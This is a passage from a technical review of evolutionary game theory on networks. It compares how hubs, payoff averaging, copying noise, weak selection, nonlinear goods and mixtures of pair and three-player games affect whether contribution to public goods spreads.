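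The cost rules have similar effects in pairwise games. At r = 1.8, if contributors pay the full cost in each game, a contributing hub with 39 neighbours who have three links each earns more than a free-riding neighbour only if it has at least five more contributing neighbours than the free-rider. If everyone splits one unit over their games, the hub needs only as many contributing neighbours as the free-rider. In simulations with 1,000 players and four neighbours on average, Pacheco and colleagues found that free-riders dominated regular networks for every r between 1 and 2. On scale-free networks, contributors could dominate even when they paid the full cost in each game, and splitting the cost increased their share throughout that range. Splitting also helped contributors survive on denser networks. At r = 1.8, those who paid in full could hardly survive with more than ten neighbours on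 average, while those who split the cost survived with about four times as many neighbours.

Pacheco and colleagues looked for the critical mass, the share of contributors above which contribution spreads, by measuring whether copying tended to raise or lower the number of contributors at each share. When players paid the full cost, scale-free networks had a clear critical mass. With the split cost, it was below 0.6 per cent, or three players out of 500, at r = 1.25. These measurements assumed that every contributor already had at least one contributing neighbour. When Pinheiro, Santos and Pacheco scattered the strategies at random in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation under the Distributed Prisoner's Dilemma*, free-riding kept its usual advantage. A hub's influence therefore needs some initial clustering of contributors, although copying tends to produce that clustering by itself.

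Perc and colleagues report that contribution in group games starts at a lower r when hubs link mainly to players with few links, and at a higher r when hubs link mainly to one another. Contributors also do better if the players with the fewest links put in the most, or if hubs receive the largest share of each group's good.

### The same K, different error rates

On a lattice, dividing the payoff gap by GK corrects for the number of games, but on a scale-free network no single correction works for every player.

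Consider two neighbours in four groups each, one of whom earns 0.1 less per group than the other, and two neighbours in 40 groups each with the same gap per group. At K = 1, the better-off player's chance of copying the worse-off one is:

| | Both in 4 groups | Both in 40 groups |
|---|---|---|
| Gap in summed payoffs | 0.4 | 4 |
| Chance of copying the worse-off neighbour | 0.40 | 0.018 |
| Gap in averaged payoffs | 0.1 | 0.1 |
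| Chance of copying the worse-off neighbour | 0.48 | 0.48 |

With summed payoffs, players in four groups choose almost at random, while players in 40 groups make this mistake in about one of every 55 comparisons. Players in 40 groups would need K = 10 to make it as often as players in four groups.

Summing payoffs also affects who copies whom. Suppose a hub earns 0.2 in each of 40 groups and its neighbour earns 0.5 in each of four. The hub's total is 8 and the neighbour's is 2, so at K = 1 the neighbour copies the hub with probability 0.998, although the hub does worse in each group. If players compared average payoffs instead, the hub would be more likely to copy the neighbour than the reverse.

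The cost rule also changes the error rate. On a regular network, splitting the cost divides every payoff by the same number, which has the same effect as multiplying the noise level K by that number. On a network with hubs, splitting the cost reduces a hub's costs far more than its income from others, so no change in K can reproduce the effect.

### Averaging the payoffs

The advantage of hubs in pairwise games largely disappears when players compare average payoffs. Antonioni and Tomassini (2012), in *Cooperation on Social Networks and Its Robustness*, simulated pair games among 4,000 players with eight neighbours on average, on scale-free networks and on networks with tight communities like those in real social networks. With summed payoffs, about 14 per cent of players contributed, averaged over the range of prisoner's dilemmas they tested. With averaged payoffs, almost nobody did, and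 the results resembled those for regular random graphs. When players combined the two measures, contribution fell as the weight on the average rose. The copying rule in these runs never favoured a worse-off neighbour, so averaging hurts contributors even without errors. It does so by removing the hubs' influence.

*Participation costs dismiss the advantage of heterogeneous networks in evolution of cooperation* argues that, in pairwise games, a fixed cost for every game played can have a similar effect. On a regular network everyone pays the same total, so the cost changes no comparison between players, but on a scale-free network hubs pay the most because they play the most games. Hubs can also regain influence if players with few links pass on their strategies less readily. In *Diversity of reproduction rate supports cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma game* (2008), also on pairwise games,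 this change allowed contributors to recover under normalised payoffs.

For group games, the clearest evidence comes from *Public goods games on any population structure* (Wang and Su, 2024). Wang and Su derived, for any network, the r above which a single contributor's chance of taking over exceeds 1/n when payoffs only slightly bias an otherwise random copying process. In their main model, players pay 1 into each group and average their payoffs over groups.

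Wang and Su's most striking example is the star, in which a hub is linked to many players, called leaves, who have no other links. On a star, selection never favours contributors in the pairwise donation game, but it does in the group game when r exceeds 4. Wang and Su explain this with a process in which one player at a time gives up their place and the neighbours compete to fill it. When the hub gives up its place, only the leaves compete for it. A contributing leaf puts one unit into its two-person group with the hub and one into the hub's large group. It gets back r/2 from the small group and almost nothing from the large one. Its other income is the same as any other leaf's, so it earns more than a free-riding leaf if r/2 exceeds 2. In the donation game a leaf gets nothing back from its own gift, so a free-riding leaf always earns more.

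When r is above 4, every player on the star gains from contributing whatever the others do. Nobody faces a dilemma, so the apparent large advantage for groups is less informative than the result for two stars with linked hubs. With averaged payoffs, Wang and Su's formula for the same process puts the threshold for linked stars at about 1.8, where every player still loses by contributing. When players sum their payoffs, the threshold falls to 1, the lowest possible value. Linked hubs therefore help contributors in group games even with averaged payoffs, and more with summed ones.

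On ordinary scale-free networks, the advantage is small. Wang and Su generated networks of 100 players with about four neighbours each and gradually strengthened newcomers' preference for well-connected players. With averaged payoffs, this lowered the required r slightly at first and then raised it. For pairwise games where payoffs have a similarly weak effect, *A Condition for Cooperation in a Game on Complex Networks* (2010) finds that regular networks favour contributors most and scale-free networks least.

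### Raising the noise

The experiments that vary K across a wide range on networks with hubs use pairwise games. Antonioni and Tomassini tried K = 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 with summed payoffs. Contribution declined as K rose, and at the highest values the network's shape hardly mattered. In *Diversity of rationality affects cooperation in spatial prisoner's dilemma game*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2008) found a sharper drop on scale-free networks of 4,225 players with four neighbours on average. At K = 1, contributors dominated for every temptation b between 1 and 2, but their share fell steeply at K = 12 and K = 60.

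The group example above suggests why the same should happen in group play. With the split cost, r = 2 and half of the other players contributing, the contributing hub earns about 6 more than a free-riding neighbour with three links. When it compares the two payoffs, the hub copies that neighbour with probability 0.002 at K = 1 and 0.35 at K = 10. At K = 10, the hub will therefore usually abandon its strategy before most of its neighbours adopt it. The threshold of 0.3 for error-free group play should hold approximately at K = 1 or below, but probably not at K = 10.

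Chen and colleagues then gave each player a noise level proportional to k raised to a power β, keeping the average noise fixed. When β was −1, so that hubs made the fewest errors, raising the average noise from 1 to 60 made little difference, and contributors still took over completely across a broad range of b. Near-random choices by other players matter little as long as hubs respond to payoffs, and a hub with 172 neighbours would have a noise level of only about 1 even when the average is 60.

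As β rises from zero and hubs get more of the noise, contribution collapses over a middle range, which Chen and colleagues call a cooperation crisis, and then recovers. They trace the collapse to players with an intermediate number of links, such as 30, whose noise is highest at these values of β. These players often copy poorer, less connected free-riders and fail to copy successful hubs. At still higher β, nearly all the noise belongs to the largest hubs, and their neighbours copy accurately. The neighbours follow a contributing hub and do well. They also follow a free-riding hub, but its income then collapses and they return to contributing, so the hub eventually copies one of them by chance.

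### Careful hubs and careful choosers

In all of these models players copy one another, and a hub that makes few errors helps contributors. Such a hub can hurt contributors when players weigh their own options instead. Roman and Brede (2017) studied pairwise games under the logit rule in *Topology-dependent rationality and quantal response equilibria in structured populations*. They assumed that better-connected players choose more accurately, perhaps because they have more information. In their main version, a player with k neighbours has noise level K = 5/k. Each link is a separate game, and the two players' choice probabilities form a quantal response equilibrium.

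Roman and Brede asked which networks bring play closest to the Nash equilibrium, in which nobody contributes in the prisoner's dilemma. Earlier work had proposed scale-free networks. Roman and Brede used a computer to rewire networks of 1,000 players and 2,000 links and found that play came closer to the equilibrium on a network with a core of about 13 hubs, all linked to one another, surrounded by players with very few links. By their measure, the distance from the Nash equilibrium, averaged over links, was 0.21 for this network, against 0.36 for scale-free, 0.39 for random and 0.40 for regular networks.

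Even so, many players in this network contribute. A hub with about 160 links contributes to a poorly connected neighbour about 0.5 per cent of the time. In this version of the game, a player whose partner free-rides earns nothing either way, so the neighbour contributes about half the time. The network scores well because nearly every link has a hub at one end, and the hubs almost always free-ride.

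The linear group game behaves similarly if players sum their payoffs, even when K is the same for everyone. Suppose r = 3, K = 1 and every group has five members. A player who contributes loses 0.4 per group. A player in four groups would lose 1.6 by contributing, and does so with probability 0.17. A player in 40 groups would lose 16, and contributes about once in nine million choices. If players instead split one unit over all their groups, each would lose 0.4 in total and contribute with probability 0.40. Splitting the contribution, which makes hubs influential under copying, thus also makes them contribute more often when they choose for themselves.

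The number of neighbours can also matter when everyone has the same number. Dubey and Chakraborty (2026), in *Stochastic evolutionary dynamics in structured populations*, studied pairwise games with three strategies on random regular networks, which have no hubs. In their model, each player's payoffs from games with its neighbours are added together, and players with higher totals reproduce slightly more often. Each offspring replaces a random neighbour of its parent. They call a strategy stable if a small number of players using the other two strategies have lower payoffs and are less likely to take over than by chance alone.

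They found critical numbers of neighbours at which a strategy gains or loses stability. In a coordination game with ten such invaders, only the strategy that does best against itself is stable when players have few neighbours, but a second convention is also stable when they have more. In a version of rock-paper-scissors where one strategy does better against itself than the others do against themselves, that strategy can be stable if the network is sparse enough, although no single strategy is stable in a large well-mixed population.

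In the donation game, Dubey and Chakraborty's formula for two strategies gives a lone contributor a lower chance of taking over than 1/n whatever the number of neighbours, and the shortfall grows in proportion to that number. Under this rule, more neighbours make the cost of contributing matter more, because each additional game adds to the contributor's total loss.

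## Weak selection on regular networks: the return needed for contribution to spread

In the limit of weak selection, payoffs barely influence copying and chance decides most of what happens. Researchers can then derive exact thresholds instead of estimating them from simulations. Biologists justify this limit on the grounds that any single game is only one of many influences on who gets copied. The clearest results are for regular networks, where every player has the same number of neighbours or belongs to the same number of groups.

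### The chance of taking over

The fixation probability of contribution is the chance that a lone contributor's strategy spreads to all n players in a population. Selection favours contribution when this probability exceeds 1/n, because if payoffs had no effect, each player on a regular network would be equally likely to have their strategy take over.

The best-known model is death-birth updating. As in Wang and Su's explanation of the star, one player at a time gives up its place, and its neighbours compete to fill it with their own strategies. Neighbours with higher payoffs are slightly more likely to succeed. For the pairwise donation game, Ohtsuki and co-authors showed in 2006 that selection under this rule favours contributors if the benefit-to-cost ratio b/c exceeds k, the number of neighbours each player has.

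This follows from comparing two neighbours of the player who is updating, a contributor and a free-rider. The updating player treats both alike, so it doesn't affect the comparison. Each of the two has k − 1 other neighbours, and because copying creates clusters, the contributor has on average exactly one more contributor among them than the free-rider has. The contributor therefore receives b more but pays c in each of its k games, so it earns more than the free-rider if b > kc.

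*Evolutionary dynamics on any population structure* (Allen, Lippner and colleagues, 2016) extended this reasoning to any network by tracing copied strategies back in time as random walks. A contributor must earn more than a random player two steps away, because players two steps apart compete for the same vacancies. On a large regular network, the paper's formula again gives k, because a random walk returns to its start after two steps with probability 1/k. In simulations, the formula was still accurate when contributing reduced a player's reproductive success by 2.5 per cent, about the reduction measured for one cooperative behaviour in yeast.

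### From pairs to groups, step by step

*Hyperedge approximation for stochastic processes on higher-order networks* extends the pairwise method to populations in which each player belongs to k groups of G members. A player's payoff is the sum of its payoffs from all k groups, and the updating player copies a fellow group member under the death-birth rule.

The method tracks the overall share p of contributors and, separately for contributors and free-riders, the probability that a group around such a player contains no other contributors, one other contributor, and so on. If payoffs had no effect, p would fluctuate without any trend, while copying would quickly bring these local probabilities to values that depend only on p, k and G. This remains nearly true under weak selection, so the method replaces the local probabilities with formulas in p.

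When each player belongs to four groups of three and contributors are very rare, a free-rider almost never shares a group with a contributor. Because players close together have often copied from the same source, a contributor has exactly one contributing partner in a given group with probability 0.24, and two with probability 0.05. That averages one third of a contributing partner per group, or one partner over three groups. For any p, k and G, a contributor has on average one more contributing neighbour across its k − 1 other groups than a free-rider has.

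These probabilities determine the average payoffs, which determine the expected change in p at one update. The ratio of this expected change to the variance of the change measures the effect of payoffs relative to chance. A standard diffusion formula then gives the probability that p rises from 1/n to 1.

In a donation game where a contributor pays c in each group and gives b to every other member, the fixation probability of a single contributor is approximately 1/n + θ(b − kc)/2, where θ is the strength of selection. Selection therefore favours contribution when b/c > k, whatever the group size. With n = 1,000, k = 4, b = 5, c = 1 and θ = 0.0001, the probability rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1.05 in 1,000, so the contributor's strategy still dies out more than 99.8 per cent of the time. In simulations of just under 100 players, with two million runs for each setting, the frequency of fixation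 matched the approximation for both donation games and public goods games.

Rewritten as a donation game, the linear public goods game has b = r/G and c = 1 − r/G per group, so the rule becomes

r/G > k/(k + 1)

When each player has four neighbours (k = 4), the threshold is a return to the contributor of 0.8 per unit contributed, so the multiplication factor r must be 1.6 in pairs and 2.4 in groups of three. At either threshold, contributing one unit lowers a player's own payoff by 0.2 per group whatever the others do, but selection still favours it.

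However, four groups of three give a player eight neighbours, while four pairs give only four. To compare the games on the same links, suppose a player meets four neighbours either in four pairs or in two groups of three. The threshold is r/G = 2/3 (r = 2) for the groups and r/G = 0.8 for the pairs. It is lower for the groups only because each unit paid in benefits two other people instead of one. When both are written as donation games, each partner must gain four times what the contributor pays for that partner. So on the same links, the pairwise rule applies exactly to a linear good shared in groups.

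### When the good is not linear

Now let each further contributor add ω times what the previous one added, with r standing for what the first contributor's unit produces. *Hyperedge approximation* gives a formula for the critical r in groups of two and three:

| Each further contributor adds | Four pairs | Four groups of three | Two groups of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| the same as the last (ω = 1) | 1.60 | 2.40 | 2.00 |
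| twice as much (ω = 2) | 1.13 | 1.22 | 0.93 |
| half as much (ω = 0.5) | 2.02 | 3.59 | 3.22 |

The formula can be rearranged into a condition on what a contributor gets back from its own unit. In a group of three, this return is r/3 for the first contributor, ωr/3 for the second and ω²r/3 for the third. A weighted average of these returns must exceed k/(k + 1). For k = 4, the weights in a group of three are 0.44, 0.36 and 0.20, in that order. In pairs, they are 0.58 and 0.42.

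If the good is linear, all these returns equal r/G and the weights don't matter, so group size only rescales r. If the good is nonlinear, group size also changes the critical r/G. With ω = 2, it drops from 0.56 in four pairs to 0.41 in four groups of three, because the larger group can have a third contributor, whose unit is worth four times the first. With ω = 0.5, it rises from 1.01 to 1.20, because the third unit is worth only a quarter of the first.

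The nonlinear thresholds are weaker results than the linear ones. With diminishing returns, a lone contributor in a group of three at the threshold gets back 1.20 for each unit it contributes. Contributing is worthwhile even when nobody else does it, so the network is not getting anyone to make a sacrifice. With synergy, a lone contributor gets back only 0.41, but a player who joins two contributors gets back 1.63. Everyone contributing and everyone free-riding are therefore both equilibria, and weak selection favours the move towards the better one. Only the linear game at its threshold is a dilemma in which every contributor loses by contributing.

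Belonging to few groups still makes it easier for contribution to spread in all three cases. As k grows, the thresholds for groups of three approach 3 for the linear good, 1.64 with synergy and 4.24 with diminishing returns. When each player belongs to only four groups, the thresholds are 15 to 25 per cent below these limits.

### Why the Fermi rule gives a different answer

On lattices, the Fermi rule at very large K favours contributors only when r is above G. This is a weak-selection limit, since payoffs hardly influence copying when K is large. Death-birth updating under weak selection on the same lattice gives a threshold well below G, because the two rules make different players compete with each other.

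Under the Fermi rule, a player compares itself with a neighbour. A contributor and a free-rider who are neighbours have, on average, the same number of contributing neighbours. The contributor has one more contributor among its other neighbours, but the free-rider has the contributor itself as a neighbour. Under death-birth updating, the competitors are two steps apart, so the free-rider does not have this extra neighbour, and the contributor has more contributing neighbours on average.

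The same reasoning applies to the overlapping groups of five on the square lattice. A contributor is ahead of a defector when r/G exceeds 5/(5 + D), where D is how many more slots filled by other contributors it has than the defector does. Wang and Szolnoki (2023), in *Inertia in spatial public goods games under weak selection*, calculated that death-birth updating favours contributors above r = 25/7, or about 3.57. This gives r/G = 0.71, which corresponds to an average D of 2. For the Fermi rule they obtained r = G on every large lattice where all positions are equivalent, which corresponds to an average D of 0.

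Wang and Szolnoki also considered an intermediate rule, in which the updating player's own strategy competes alongside those of its neighbours. It gives a threshold of about 3.95 on the square lattice. They then made players reluctant to change strategy, whatever the payoffs. As this inertia grows, the threshold rises towards 5, because the comparison with direct neighbours carries more weight. Under the Fermi rule, inertia does not affect the threshold.

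They repeated the death-birth calculation for larger neighbourhoods on the square lattice. The table sets their results beside those for two-person public goods games on the same links:

| Neighbours per player | Critical r/G in pairs | Critical r/G in overlapping groups |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| 8 | 0.89 | 0.64 |
| 12 | 0.92 | 0.65 |
| 24 | 0.96 | 0.64 |

Having more neighbours makes pairwise play harder for contributors but makes little difference in group play. In Wang and Szolnoki's formula, the average D for groups is 2 plus the average number of neighbours that two linked players share. That number is zero on the lattice with four neighbours per player, three with eight, and twelve with 24. Triangles therefore help contributors here. Wang and Su found the same on small-world networks, which have many triangles and a few long-range links, though the effect was clear only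 under death-birth updating.

Comparing the games at equal r/G makes group play look more favourable to contributors than it is, though. At the threshold of 0.71, each contributor gives every other group member ten times what it loses per member, while the pairwise game needs a ratio of four. If players earn only from the group centred on themselves, the critical r/G is 0.5 for any number of neighbours k, which means a ratio of k, as in pairwise play. Interacting beyond direct neighbours makes it harder for contribution to spread under death-birth updating with weak selection, whereas it helped contributors survive on the square lattice when players copied almost without error under the Fermi rule.

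A similar caution applies to Wang and Su's survey of all 12,111 connected networks with three to eight players. In the group game, selection can favour contributors on all of them except the fully connected networks if r is large enough. In the pairwise donation game, selection can favour donors on none of the networks under the Fermi rule, and on fewer than half under death-birth updating. But the r required in the group game may be so large that players get back more from their own contribution than they put in, which cannot happen in the donation game. For one of their real networks, the alliances among 16 tribes in New Guinea, the thresholds run from 1.83 to 2.33 times the average number of neighbours, which is 7.25. The lowest threshold is therefore r = 13.3, but the average group has only 8.25 members, so a selfish player in a group of that size would benefit from contributing.

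### Rare mutations and a second test

Once a strategy takes over, it stays unless mutation, the random exploration of strategies, reintroduces the other. If mutation is rare, the population spends nearly all its time with everyone contributing or everyone free-riding, and occasionally switches between the two. Contributors are then more common in the long run if a lone contributor is more likely to take over a population of free-riders than a lone free-rider is to take over a population of contributors.

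For linear goods this test gives the same thresholds as the comparison with 1/n, but for nonlinear goods it does not. The 1/n test starts with a single contributor, so it gives most weight to what the first contributor gets back. The two-way test treats both strategies alike. In pairs it weights the first and second contributors equally, and for k = 4 in groups of three the weights become 0.32, 0.36 and 0.32. The critical values of r for four groups per player change accordingly:

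| | Pairs, 1/n test | Pairs, two-way test | Threes, 1/n test | Threes, two-way test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ω = 2 | 1.13 | 1.07 | 1.22 | 1.04 |
| ω = 0.5 | 2.02 | 2.13 | 3.59 | 4.14 |

With synergy, groups of three now need a slightly lower r than pairs, even before dividing r by group size. Exploration thus helps contributors when there is synergy and hurts them when returns diminish.

*Evolutionary Games of Multiplayer Cooperation on Graphs* (Peña, Wu and colleagues, 2016) derives the two-way test for any game that a player plays with all of its neighbours at once. The test uses weights called structure coefficients, which depend on the network and the updating rule but not on the payoffs. We can read the weights as the probabilities that 0, 1, 2 or more of a player's co-players share its strategy. Selection favours contributing if, averaged over these probabilities, a contributor would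 earn less if everyone in its group, itself included, switched strategy.

On a large random network where everyone has three neighbours, the weights for zero, one, two and three like-minded co-players are 0.05, 0.22, 0.42 and 0.31. In a large well-mixed population, each weight is 0.25. The difference matters most for goods with a threshold. Suppose a good is worth B to each of four people, contributing costs C, and the good appears only if at least m people contribute. In a well-mixed population, contribution spreads if B/C > 4, whatever m is. On the network, B/C has to exceed 3.2 if m is 1 or 4, but only 1.45 if m is 2 or 3. The network helps far more when m is 2 or 3 because contributors who cluster often meet the threshold without everyone's help.

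Peña and colleagues simulated the volunteer's dilemma (m = 1) with 100 players and ten million runs per setting. Results on random regular networks matched the theory. But on rings and lattices with six or more neighbours, contributors needed a higher B/C than in a well-mixed population. The theory ignores loops, which are common in these networks. For linear goods, however, under death-birth updating and weak selection, a network is always at least as good for contributors as a well-mixed population of the same size. So whether a network promotes contribution depends on the type of good as well as the network.

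A single number isn't enough to rank networks for group games, because a game among k + 1 players can need as many as k structure coefficients, whereas a two-player game with two strategies needs only one. *Evolutionary multiplayer games on graphs with edge diversity* (Su, Zhou and Wang, 2018) describes work by McAvoy and Hauert on when a multiplayer game can be reduced to interactions among fewer players. They found that even a simple population structure can greatly complicate the reduction. Su and colleagues studied a good that requires at least one contributor from each of two kinds of worker. When a player had just one neighbour of its own kind and many of the other, the benefit needed for contribution to spread was much lower than for a good that required any two contributors. It was much higher when nearly all the player's neighbours were of its own kind.

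Wang, Perc and Szolnoki (2024), in *Evolutionary dynamics of any multiplayer game on regular graphs*, derived equations for any number of strategies and applied them to a game with a third strategy, in which contributors also pay to punish free-riders. In a well-mixed population, punishment does not really solve the free-riding problem, because contributors who leave the punishing to others do better than those who punish. On a regular network, they found that above a critical strength of punishment, either free-riders die out or the three strategies replace one another in a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors.

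### Frequent exploration and copying successful groups

When exploration is common, neither strategy ever takes over, and the natural measure is the average share of contributors over a long time. Wang, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *When groups attract*, say that selection favours contributors if this share is above one half. In their model, a player explores at a rate v, and otherwise picks one of its groups and then copies one member of that group, possibly itself. Payoffs can influence the choice of group, the choice of member, or both.

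Under weak selection, the share of contributors is one half plus a small correction that depends on payoffs and vanishes as v approaches 1. In their approximation for large networks where every player belongs to k groups of G, the rate v drops out of the thresholds. Exploration then changes the size of the contributors' majority, but not the return at which they gain it. The copying rule changes that return a great deal:

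| What payoffs influence | Critical r/G | k = 4, pairs | k = 4, threes | k = 4, fives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of member | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Choice of group | k/(k + G − 1) | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Both | (kG + k)/(kG + k + G − 1) | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.86 |

When players choose whom to copy by individual success within one group, the threshold is r = G, as under the Fermi rule, because a free-rider always earns more than a contributor in the group they share. For pairs, the two rules are identical. Choosing a group by its average earnings instead favours contributors, because groups with more contributors earn more. In pairs, this gives the same threshold as death-birth updating, because a player's own payoff counts equally in all its pairs and only its neighbours' payoffs distinguish them. The condition for contribution to spread is r > kG/(k + G − 1). As groups grow, this threshold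 falls relative to G, and it never exceeds k.

This advantage requires several groups to compare. If the whole population is one group, copying from successful groups is random copying, and contributors gain nothing. Wang and colleagues also computed thresholds for 24 real networks of 31 to 510 people, including co-authors, politicians and email users. Choosing by group success had the lowest threshold on every network. Across the five political networks, the average critical r/G was 0.10 when payoffs influenced only the choice of group, 0.85 when they influenced both choices, and 1.21 when they influenced only the choice of member.

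In a further version, players copied both another player's strategy and that player's rule for choosing whom to copy. Choosing by group success became the most common rule among contributors and the least common among free-riders. On one co-authorship network, contributors who chose by group success made up 15.1 per cent of the population, compared with 12.8 and 12.7 per cent for contributors using the other two rules. Contribution can therefore spread even when some players explore at random, but it matters whether the players who copy choose by individual success or by group success.

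Group copying can also involve conformity, which pairwise copying cannot represent because a pair contains only one other person. *Hyperedge approximation* adds a parameter λ that makes a strategy disproportionately attractive when more members of a group already hold it. For linear goods in four groups of three, with a cost of 1, the critical r rises from 2.4 to about 2.9 when λ is 5. Conformity disadvantages a lone contributor, who is nearly always in the minority. A preference for novelty (a negative λ) lowers the threshold below 2.4.

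## Mixtures of pair games and three-player games on hypergraphs: sudden transitions and whether groups are needed for them

People who interact in pairs usually also meet in larger groups. Civilini, Sadekar and colleagues (2023), in *Explosive cooperation in social dilemmas on higher-order networks*, modelled a population of imitators who play both pair games and three-player games. In their model, contributors die out if every game is a pair game, but once a third of the games have three players, half of the population can suddenly keep contributing. Civilini and colleagues presented this as a new explanation of how cooperation survives. Villegas and Meloni (2026), in *Directed percolation in higher-order social dilemmas*, replied that pairwise interactions can produce the same jump. The two sides agree about almost all the mathematics but disagree about what it shows.

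### A jump at one third

Every pair plays a prisoner's dilemma. Two contributors earn 1 each and two free-riders earn 0. When a contributor meets a free-rider, the free-rider earns T, which is above 1, and the contributor earns S, which is below 0. In the three-player game, each player still earns 1 if all three contribute and 0 if nobody does, a lone free-rider earns T, and a lone contributor earns S. The only new payoffs are for a player facing one contributor and one free-rider, who earns g more by contributing than by free-riding.

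The published example has T = 1.1, S = −0.1 and g = 0.5. In a pair game, contributing then costs a player 0.1 whatever the partner does. In a three-player game the gain from contributing depends on the others:

| Other contributors in the group of three | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain from contributing | −0.1 | 0.5 | −0.1 |

The three-player game therefore has two kinds of equilibrium, one in which nobody contributes and one in which exactly two players do.

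Suppose a share p of a large well-mixed population contributes. A player's two partners include exactly one contributor with probability 2p(1 − p), and the average gain from contributing in a three-player game is 1.2p(1 − p) − 0.1. If a share δ of all games have three players, the average gain is

1.2 δ p(1 − p) − 0.1

For any payoffs, the formula is S + (cδ − b − 2S)p − cδp², where b = T − S − 1 and c = 2g + b. The number c is zero when each additional contributor among the others changes the gain by the same amount, as in any group game that reduces to pair games. The quadratic term thus measures how far the three-player game is from linear.

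Under the Fermi rule, the share of contributors rises when this gain is positive and falls when it is negative. Since p(1 − p) is at most 1/4, the gain in the example is at most 0.3δ − 0.1, so contributors always decline if δ is below one third. If δ is above one third, the gain is positive over a middle range of p. The lower end of that range is the critical mass, and from any starting share above it, the share of contributors settles at the upper end.

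| Share of three-player games | Critical mass | Stable share of contributors |
|---|---|---|
| below 1/3 | none | 0 |
| 1/3 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.4 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 0.5 | 0.21 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.91 |

The stable share of contributors jumps from 0 to one half at δ = 1/3, which is why Civilini and colleagues call the transition explosive. The share never reaches 1, because a player grouped with two contributors still earns 0.1 more by free-riding.

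In a well-mixed population, an ordinary pair game cannot have both a critical mass and a stable mixture of cooperators and defectors. With one partner, the gain from cooperating is linear in p, the fraction of cooperators, so it crosses zero at most once. In the prisoner's dilemma it never crosses zero, because it is negative at both p = 0 and p = 1. In a three-player game the gain can be quadratic in p, and a quadratic can cross zero twice, once at the critical mass and once at the stable mixture.

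In simulations on random hypergraphs of 1,000 players with 20 games each on average, the stable shares and the onset agreed with the well-mixed formula, so the hypergraph has very little effect here. The result depends on the payoffs, particularly on g being positive. If g were negative, contributing would lower a player's payoff in every situation, the average gain would be negative at every p, and contributors would die out in a well-mixed population however many three-player games were played. The three-player game therefore has a milder dilemma than the pair game it replaces, as well as more players.

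### What noise moves and what it leaves alone

The noise K does not affect the results in the table. In a large well-mixed population, the share of contributors p changes at the rate p(1 − p) × tanh(gain/2K), where tanh has the same sign as its argument and levels off at 1. The rate is zero exactly where the gain is zero, so more noise slows the change without moving the resting points. K here is the noise per game. Players compare payoffs summed over all their games, so the setting Civilini and colleagues used, 20 games per player and K = 20, gives a noise of 1 per game. The preprint of their paper used T = 1.5, S = −0.5 and g = 2.5, which makes every gain exactly five times as large as in the published example. This has the same effect as dividing K by five, and the onset is again at one third. Civilini and colleagues also report consistent results for noise at least ten times higher and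 ten times lower.

Noise does change how long contributors last in a finite population. Under the Fermi rule, the next change in the number of contributors is exp(gain/K) times as likely to be upward as downward. Take 1,000 players, half of the games with three players, and K = 1 per game. Multiplying these ratios over every step from the critical mass of 21 per cent contributors to the stable share of 79 per cent shows that the population is at the stable share about 200 million times as often as at the critical mass, so it will practically never fall back by chance. At K = 10 the factor is only about 7, and the contributors will soon drop below the critical mass and disappear. A population of 100 players is just as fragile at K = 1. The simulations could not show this because their method, which returns a run to an earlier state whenever one strategy dies out, finds the stable states but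 does not measure how long they last.

Random exploration has a larger effect. At K = 1 per game and with half of the games three-player, contributors below the critical mass decline so slowly that exploration in about 0.5 per cent of updates outweighs the decline. A large population that starts with no contributors then passes the critical mass unaided and settles at about three quarters contributors. At K = 0.1 per game, payoff differences favour free-riding more strongly, and the population needs exploration in about 5 per cent of updates. The population therefore needs an initial critical mass of contributors only when players explore less than these rates.

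### What makes the effect stronger or weaker

In the original model, each player uses the same strategy in every game. In *Drivers of cooperation in social dilemmas on higher-order networks* (Sadekar, Civilini and colleagues, 2025), players have one strategy for pairs and another for groups of three. Each of the 1,500 players has four pair games and two three-player games, and most of the three-player payoffs are doubled so that one group counts as much as two pairs. The simulations varied g, the rate at which players copy a neighbour's group strategy for their own pair games or the reverse, and the overlap, which is the share of linked pairs who also meet in a group.

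If players never copy strategies between pairs and groups, contribution in groups doesn't increase contribution in pairs. When g is at least 0.4, players contribute in their groups and free-ride in their pairs, so half of all strategies are to contribute. When g is lower, they free-ride in both. A little copying between the two usually reduces contribution, because free-riding spreads from pairs to groups. With more copying, contribution spreads from groups to pairs, and overall contribution is at least as high as when players have a single strategy.

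Overlap raises contribution only if players often copy across the two kinds of game. At g = 0.1, it has no effect when 30 per cent of copying is across games. At 60 per cent, contribution rises once the overlap exceeds 0.7, and at 90 per cent everybody contributes when the overlap exceeds 0.9. For negative g, where the three-player game is a strict dilemma, most players free-ride, but 10 to 20 per cent can keep contributing when the overlap and the rate of copying across games are high. A well-mixed population with a single strategy per player would lose all its contributors, so the structure must help them persist in this case, though not by much.

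The payoffs of Civilini and colleagues do not come from any particular public good. Llabrés, Sadekar and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence of cooperation in nonlinear higher-order public goods games*, used the familiar good in which each further contributor adds ω times what the last one added. In a well-mixed population, the gain from contributing 1 in a group of G players is

(r/G) × (1 + (ω − 1)p)^(G − 1) − 1

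where r is again what the first contributor's unit produces. For groups of three with ω = 0.5, contributors appear gradually once r exceeds 3 and take over completely at r = 12. With ω = 2, everybody contributing is stable from r = 0.75 upwards and everybody free-riding is stable up to r = 3. In between there is a critical mass, which is 22 per cent at r = 2.

The formula also applies to G = 2. A pair game with ω = 2 has two stable states for r between 1 and 2, and at r = 1.5 its critical mass is one third. Increasing returns can therefore produce a sudden transition and a critical mass without a third player. Increasing returns are not always necessary either, since the pairwise games of Pacheco and colleagues on networks with hubs also had a critical mass.

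Llabrés and colleagues prove that if returns increase in both pairs and threes, or diminish in both, the mixture behaves like a game with one group size and shifted thresholds. Mixing adds something new only when returns increase in one and diminish in the other. The population can then have two possible outcomes that both include contributors, and its starting point determines which occurs. For example, suppose 10 per cent of games have three players, with ω = 3 in threes, ω = 0.5 in pairs and r = 2.1. A population with few contributors settles at about 9 per cent contributors, while one that starts above 60 per cent reaches full contribution.

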